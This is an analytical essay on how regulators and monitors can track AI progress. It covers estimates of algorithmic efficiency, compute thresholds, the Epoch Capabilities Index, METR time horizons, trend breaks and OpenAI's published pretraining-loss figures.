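| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI, measured | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | Mostly 10–100×, depending on the models included |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Catching up, the following year | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
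| Anson Ho, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Anson Ho worked on the first two studies and published the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, after reviewing the other estimates. Ho acknowledged that the evidence is poor and that the exact number could change from day to day.

The 3× figure is older and leaves out the gain from reasoning models. The benchmark-based estimates include some of that gain, but they can be too high if models were trained to do well on the benchmarks.

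Unlike the other figures, MIRI's measures catching up, which means reaching a level that somebody else has already reached. A follower knows that the goal is possible, may know how the leader did it, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs. Progress at the frontier means the leading developers getting more from their own compute. For that reason, Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled. Including them barely changed the estimate, from 6-fold to 5-fold, but undisclosed distillation makes that comparison unreliable.

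A commenter on the MIRI analysis objected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which are both widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. MIRI repeated the analysis without them, which lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections still hold. Newer models have had more chance to train on material resembling the tests, and reasoning models get part of their score from inference compute that the method doesn't count.

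Their forecasts were closer to each other than the argument suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 using an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI predicted that a year later, the model scoring 65 with the least compute would need about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of about 13-fold. The deadline passed in September 2026, so a monitor can now score both forecasts if the index still uses the same tests.

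The 3× estimate seems too low for catching up, and the 60× estimate seems to rely too much on the choice of weights. Ho's 10× is a sensible central value, but a monitor should use the whole range in any calculation that includes it.

### Whitfill's criticism

Statistical estimates can also go wrong because developers choose how much compute and data to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 study treated every developer's software as equally good at any given date. Some developers are ahead of others, and that probably affects how large a dataset they train on.

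The direction of the error depends on which developers scale up. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the estimated effect of data includes some of the gains from better methods, so the estimate of software progress is too low. If developers with good methods can beat competitors with less data, the estimate of software progress is too high.

Whitfill simulated this using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ.

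Some evidence suggests that the real estimate was too high. In the 2024 study's equation, an exponent measures how quickly loss falls as the dataset grows. The study estimated it at about 0.04, while controlled experiments had found about 0.37. The growth rate of software progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two numbers could differ for other reasons. Taken literally, it would cut the estimated gain from 2.8-fold to about 1.12-fold a year, and the study's total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Threefold seems too low, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer in controlled experiments. The criticism is a good reason to distrust the old estimate's narrow interval, but not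 to assume that software hardly improved.

The newer methods avoid part of the problem. Ho and colleagues estimate the effect of compute within single model families, so differences between developers don't distort k, but this leaves them with only 12 models. MIRI's method doesn't estimate the effect of compute, though it still depends on which models developers chose to train. Whitfill prefers to solve the problem with experiments in which researchers assign the compute themselves.

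### Searching for a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations of that kind to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. Most single components made little difference. A newer activation function raised efficiency by 17%, a better way of encoding word order raised it by 44%, and moving the step that keeps numbers in range earlier raised it by 87%. The whole change from the LSTM produced the 7.9-fold gain already mentioned.

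They then added rough figures from other research for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which still left a gap of about 290-fold.

The ablations had used very small models, so the next experiment tested whether the gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, then fitted this curve to each:

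loss − 1.9 = A × (training compute)^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. Ho's figures for the Transformer's growing advantage came from an earlier version of this experiment.

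Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage from switching to the Transformer. Another 3.7-fold comes from rebalancing model size and training data, after Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. That gain also increases with scale. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. That leaves a 6.5-fold gap, which better data and untested techniques might explain.

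The two changes that gain value with scale account for 88% of the doublings in the 3,360-fold total. At 10^16 FLOP, total progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

A separate comparison also points to slower progress at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the developer of nanochat, a small open model, matched GPT-2's performance seven years later at 1/600th of the training cost. Cheaper hardware accounts for 6-fold of this reduction and faster software for 2.5-fold, though both figures are the essay's guesses. Removing both leaves a 40-fold gain in compute efficiency, or 1.7-fold a year.

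The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured rate of software progress. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. Anyone estimating software progress therefore needs to state which older method they used for comparison and at what amount of compute.

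*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show why this matters for forecasts:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the software and T is training compute. If both equal 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 100 without adding compute doesn't change it. Real software progress depends less on compute than this, but a forecaster who assumes it doesn't depend on compute at all will overestimate progress if compute stops growing.

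### How far small experiments can be trusted

The economics paper treats Gundlach and colleagues' result as conclusive, but their experiments can't support that much confidence. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the rule of thumb. The estimate for 2023 therefore extrapolates the curve to 65,000 times that much compute.

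Small errors grow over that distance. If the true difference between the two exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the ICML conference gives 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the later version of the paper.

Another weakness is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Similarly, SGD, an older training method, looked much worse than the usual method for training Transformers until researchers found settings that almost closed the gap.

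The finding that some techniques help more at larger scales is more reliable than any estimate of the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured progress across the range Gundlach and colleagues tested. The exact size of that progress at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is unknown because nobody has published this experiment with large models.

### Techniques that a small test can miss

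Suppose a new technique makes training 20% less efficient at 10^19 FLOP (a 0.8-fold gain), but its gain rises 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A monitor who tests it only at 10^19 FLOP will discard it, even though it gives a 1.8-fold gain at 10^21 and a 9-fold gain at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues think techniques like this may exist.

The opposite mistake happens too. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail at scale.

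Testing at several sizes helps with both. Training old and new versions at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would take about 15,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $46,000 at $3 an hour, before any tuning. The monitor should check how large the gain is and whether it rises or falls with scale. Even with four sizes, the monitor has to extrapolate a long way, so this test can justify moving a technique up a watch list but can't settle its value at the frontier.

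Developers can make a better estimate because they can rerun new methods at an old scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain is 3.3-fold. The company then uses the new methods to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

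The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 measures how much of the gain depended on the bigger budget. Davidson expects this difference to be small when a company compares methods a few months or a year apart, because compute hasn't grown much in the meantime. It can be much larger in a comparison that goes back to 2012. Gundlach and colleagues' finding therefore weakens the long historical estimates more than a company's recent ones. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed for the calculation.

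### How much compute it takes to invent a technique

Barnett's catalogue suggests that many techniques did not take large experiments to develop, so a monitor watching research clusters could miss them. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours at 40% utilisation. Either a limit of eight H100s or a cap at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the techniques.

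Among techniques that needed significant compute, however, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, a typical technique in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop.

These figures count only the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique. They leave out failed attempts and later tests of whether the technique holds up at scale, which may take much more compute. These omissions matter most for scale-dependent techniques. Researchers under a compute cap might still have invented the Transformer but been unable to learn how good it was.

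Research compute may also matter more than Barnett's analysis suggests. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so halving research compute would slow progress by 27%. The exponents are assumptions, but the model accounts for how many ideas researchers can test, which Barnett's catalogue can't show. A cap that leaves half of all techniques possible might still delay most of them.

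### What happens to a compute threshold

A threshold stays the same while the compute needed for a given capability falls:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ (yearly gain)^t

The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is California's threshold. Reproducing it immediately would take about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly $210 million at $3 an hour.

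| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after three years | Time to reach the EU's 10^25 | Cost after three years at today's chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years | $26 million |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | $7.7 million |
| 10× | 10^23 | 1 year | $210,000 |

If the combined gain is 2× a year, the EU threshold would still cover a new model with this capability after three years. At 3×, the threshold would no longer cover it, but only a well-funded group could afford the training run. At 10×, a small company could afford it.

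Three years of compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Ho's 80% range of 2–50× gives estimates from 1.25 × 10^25 down to 8 × 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 could perform the lower figure in about 23 days. So little compute is unlikely to be enough for a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, so the highest measured rates probably can't last for three years.

Catch-up rates fit this calculation because it estimates when others can reproduce an existing capability. These rates include gains from distillation, so a group that can't get outputs from a stronger model should expect slower progress. Smaller training runs also lose some of the benefit of techniques that work best at scale, so a rate measured between two large runs may not hold down to 10^23 FLOP. Better data filtering has the opposite effect because it seems to help small models most. A regulator setting a review date for a threshold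 could plan for a 10× fall in required compute per year and check the actual rate every few months.

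## Using capability tests to catch what input counts miss

To check how fast a capability is getting cheaper, a regulator has to test finished models. Those tests also detect the effects of enablers that nobody has named. Suppose a developer privately improves its text filter, its reinforcement-learning tasks and its attention kernel. A count of inputs would leave out any of these changes that the regulator didn't know about. Testing the new model would still show the resulting gains, as long as the test covers the skills that improved.

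Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, give some evidence that compute counts miss some improvements. They predicted leading models' benchmark scores from either training compute or release date, in both cases by first predicting a general measure of capability. With the best measure, the typical error was 8 percentage points using the date and 10.5 using compute. A release date is a proxy for all improvements made by then, including uncounted ones, though it contains no technical information itself. The evidence is modest, because compute did slightly better when they skipped the intermediate step (11.9 points against 12.5).

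### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. At first every model fails it, and later every leading model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one index, using a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The software estimates all of these numbers together from the published scores. It can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

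A model scores about 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

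Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so a change in the growth rate can't come from assumptions about either. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an index number, which means Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks.

The index can hide differences between skills. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* therefore uses four skill scores instead of one. A regulator who worries about cyberattacks should track cybersecurity scores separately, because two models with the same index score could differ greatly in that skill.

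### How METR measures time horizons

At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, wanted a measure with a unit that people understand. They chose the time that skilled people need for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
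2. It puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each real task.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The curve has this form, where s measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)

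GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give a logistic slope, s, of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should succeed on about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. METR compares its human testers to new hires because the testers lack an experienced employee's background. An employee who knows the project might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour task".

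In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, had predicted that growth would slow from this rate in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

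### The trend breaks of 2024

The best index score grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizon grew about 40% faster after October 2024. Both dates are approximate. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so if reasoning models caused the acceleration, April is too early. Ho and colleagues, who developed the index's method, tested it on a simple case with one sudden break and point out that real accelerations may be gradual.

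Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more thoroughly on four series: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, used them to predict the following months, and compared the errors.

On the first three, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up.

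WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for those conditions. The other three series are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in law or management may not have sped up. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could be too little to reveal a real change.

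Epoch AI published this analysis two years after April 2024. A monitor could have noticed the change sooner, but probably not within weeks. Epoch AI found growth of 6 index points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for models with it. If growth rises from the first rate to the second, the best model's lead over the old trend increases by two-thirds of a point a month. For leading models at the end of 2025, the lower end of the 90% interval was about 2.5 to 3.5 points below the central score. It would therefore take four or five months for a single model's score to exceed the old trend by that much, and a monitor would want to see a second or third such model before concluding that the change was lasting.

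### What the industry curve hides

The industry's best score at any time belongs to one company, so a shift at that company can look like a shift at every company. The table shows each company's best index score in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025.

| Company | End of June 2024 | End of 2024 | End of June 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 128.3 | 142.3 | 148.8 | 152.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 132.3 | 132.3 | 146.2 | 154.0 |
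| Anthropic | 130.0 | 134.1 | 143.1 | 149.9 |
| Best of the three | 132.3 | 142.3 | 148.8 | 154.0 |

The older scores are uncertain by several points, but the difference in timing is large. OpenAI gained 14 points in the second half of 2024, while Google DeepMind gained nothing and Anthropic gained 4. Google DeepMind gained the same 14 points in the first half of 2025.

nostalgebraist, who wrote the blog post on text shortages that misled the 2022 tournament, has also looked at the index company by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 trend break reflected a change at OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled, it overtook its competitors, and its curve became the industry's. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead.

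In nostalgebraist's account, each company doubled its speed once, but someone who looked only at the industry curve might conclude that progress had doubled twice and was now four times as fast. A monitor should therefore keep one curve per company and, when the industry curve breaks, check who was leading before and after the break.

### When the tests become too easy

Most tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR released a larger set with longer tasks in January 2026. By early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the benchmark nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves almost every task, a few failures on a few long tasks determine its estimated time horizon.

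In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. After Opus 4.6's result, she thought this was far too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. METR had changed the tasks again by then, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that one noisy result from a saturated test shouldn't move a forecast far.

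New tasks can also change the estimated trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that replacing the old task set with the new one cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. A regulator that had promised to act when the doubling time fell below 100 days would have had to act because METR changed its tasks. Running both sets on the same models would show how much of a change came from the tasks.

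Choices in the analysis also matter more near saturation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a correction to the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Rules should therefore rely more on the doubling time than on the horizon in hours.

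Even the doubling time measures progress consistently only if each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by April 2025, when o3 reached 1 hour 32 minutes, so a doubling since then probably represents more progress than an earlier one.

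*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* takes this doubt further, arguing that a higher score is a reason to think one model is better than another but doesn't show how much better, and that without knowing this, nobody can say whether progress is speeding up. I think it goes a little too far to ignore the trend breaks for this reason, since three differently built measures showed them.

 

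Monitors can also ask questions that require only a ranking of models, such as how many months a second company takes to match the leader or whether a model reached a given score earlier than forecasters expected.

Harder tests are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Many of the models' remaining weaknesses involve judgement, which a program can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Tests of judgement need expert graders for each new model.

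### Tuning, delays and unreleased models

Developers can train for a test, deliberately or not. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only about 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most in early 2025, and that their topics were public. Many were cybersecurity contests, so a developer who trained on similar contests could have lengthened its model's time horizon without improving much else. METR has since added tasks, but a monitor should still keep some tasks secret and compare scores on the secret and public ones.

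Success on tidy tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, an estimate converted from index scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

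Part of that gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's own best figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was less than a fifth of that at 50%. Applying the same ratio to the 27 hours would give about 5 hours at 80%, which is still 25 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible. A regulator can reasonably use time horizons to follow the pace of change, but not to estimate how much of a job AI can do.

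Results also arrive late. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, and its policy is to publish a result only once the model is public. The delay after release was 25 days for Claude Opus 4.5, 55 for GPT-5.2 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro, but there was none for o3, based on METR's log and Epoch AI's release dates. If the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60% in 77 days.

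METR skips some models. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a result included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a flat stretch in the chart could mean that nobody had tested the leading model. Models that a company uses internally but has not released don't appear in public series, so evaluators have started to ask for access to them.

### How a weak scaffold understates ability

Testers have to draw out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%. A regulator who had only the first result would have underestimated the model's success rate by almost half.

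They therefore made two sets of forecasts for January 2026, one for their simple scaffold and one for the best scaffolds available. They used a straight line to predict a leading model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. Chatbot Arena ratings are based on users' votes between two answers.

The table compares the forecasts with the AI Digest survey's median forecasts and the results at the end of 2025. The forecasts include those in Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the study.

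| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | — | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The method was about as accurate as the survey on the first two benchmarks, and wrong in the same directions. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the shift to reasoning. The forecast was too low for Cybench but not for SWE-bench Verified.

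On RE-Bench, they expected models to match human experts around December 2026, but models did so about a year earlier. That was within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful for planning. They forecast only simple-scaffold performance on this benchmark, so better elicitation may explain part of the error.

Scoring the simple-scaffold forecasts would require rerunning the same scaffold on newer models, and the published records don't include those reruns. A monitor who tests old and new models each year, with and without the latest scaffold, would already have this kind of data.

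### Finding the cause of a trend break

A trend break shows that something changed, but several enablers often change at once. In 2024, developers increased inference compute, reinforcement learning and the length of models' reasoning within a few months of each other, and test scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

The late-2025 speed-up at Anthropic is even harder to explain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

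Outsiders have proposed other explanations. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and got quite a good fit by assuming a jump with Mythos, a new family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI is speeding up research, progress should keep accelerating, and OpenAI should see a second break as its own agents improve. If Anthropic was catching up on a known technique, its growth should settle at the new rate. Quarterly figures for reinforcement-learning compute would help decide between them, because the catch-up explanation implies a sharp rise in that compute just before the break.

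A monitor can first use input records to work out how much of a capability gain compute explains. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used to estimate software progress, fivefold growth in training compute adds about 0.27 to capability, and a normal year of better software adds about 0.30. Suppose capability rises by 0.90 in a year when compute grew fivefold. Subtracting the compute contribution leaves 0.63, about twice what software adds in a normal year, so the monitor should look for a cause other than compute.

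Retesting can narrow the search further, as the table shows.

| Pattern in the tests | Likely source | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| The gain shrinks when old and new models get equal token budgets | More inference per answer | Tokens per task |
| The gain shrinks when both models use the same simple scaffold | Better scaffolds | Public leaderboards for agents |
| The gain appears only where a program can check answers | Reinforcement learning | Post-training FLOP and spending on environments |
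| The gain appears in one subject | New training data or distillation | Data suppliers' revenue and job advertisements |
| The gain appears in every subject | Pretraining data, model design or scale | Training FLOP, the crossed data experiment and pretraining loss |

Dates help rule out possible causes, since a cause has to come before the training run it affected. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) uses public information this way to explain a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. gw presents this as the best explanation so far, but not as proven.

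Differences between companies can also help show whether a new technique caused a break in a capability trend. If it did, companies that adopted the technique later should show a later break, and those that never adopted it should show none. If retesting confirms a gain and no input record explains it, the monitor has probably found an enabler that nobody outside the company is tracking, and should ask the company what changed.

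## Measuring from inside the companies

Outsiders can't ask a company what changed unless they know that something did. In February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve several times faster than before, but public capability indices showed no trend break. The clearest evidence was a figure that OpenAI recorded for its models but didn't publish until late November.

### OpenAI's loss figures

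*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discloses the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki conceded that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify the release.

The unit is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers calculate it. They take text that the model has not seen, look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

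log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the negative natural logs are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 has started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. They were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

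Very little of the improvement came in the middle of the period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. But METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

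### Nine months of detection lag

Outsiders learned of the break about nine months after it happened. At the new rate, loss had fallen by roughly 0.12 in that time, while the old trend implied a fall of less than 0.02. The same fall would have taken OpenAI more than five years at the old rate.

A monitor with full access to OpenAI's figures would not have known in February either. After the break, the gap between the new trend and the old one widened by about 0.011 a month, but model size alone can produce a larger gap than that. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had a loss about 0.026 lower than that of o3, which came out soon afterwards. A monitor who waited for a gap larger than 0.026 would have needed two to three months, and perhaps another month or two for a second model to confirm it.

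That would still have cut the detection lag roughly in half. It might have cut it by more, because the fit uses release dates, while a company knows a model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, before post-training.

### Why loss might have fallen faster

Research at OpenAI may have sped up, possibly with help from AI. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. But a forecast for next year is weak evidence about what caused the break in February.

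gw's explanation, that two years of delayed progress arrived at once, fits the timing. About five to six months separated the first model to benefit, code-named Spud, from GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining, apply two years of accumulated research and then scale up in one or more overlapping runs.

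The long-run average also fits gw's account. Loss fell from 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 four years later, or about 0.06 a year. A backlog would make loss fall more slowly than that for a while, then faster. A lasting acceleration could produce the same pattern, so only results from later models can distinguish the two. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the decline should slow once the backlog is gone.

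The third possibility is a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement error explains the break, but worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier trend look too flat, which would exaggerate the sevenfold ratio.

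Ord also objected that the test set consists of code, which recent models have had more training on. Ivanov checked this on open models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using three collections of code, web text and other material written after all the models' training data. Loss on the three collections correlated strongly, which suggests that testing on code doesn't distort the results much, though OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

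Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that the acceleration isn't only a measurement error. Jared Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that METR sees the loss fall faster in 2026 there too, though less clearly. METR thinks the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's explanation for the size of OpenAI's break, but a backlog at one company can't explain all of the acceleration.

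Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would help a monitor more than any further analysis of dates. If the newest models used far more compute, much of OpenAI's improvement came from larger training runs. If they did not, better methods or data must account for it.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposes that developers use loss to slow themselves down. They would agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits"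 for training, but*.

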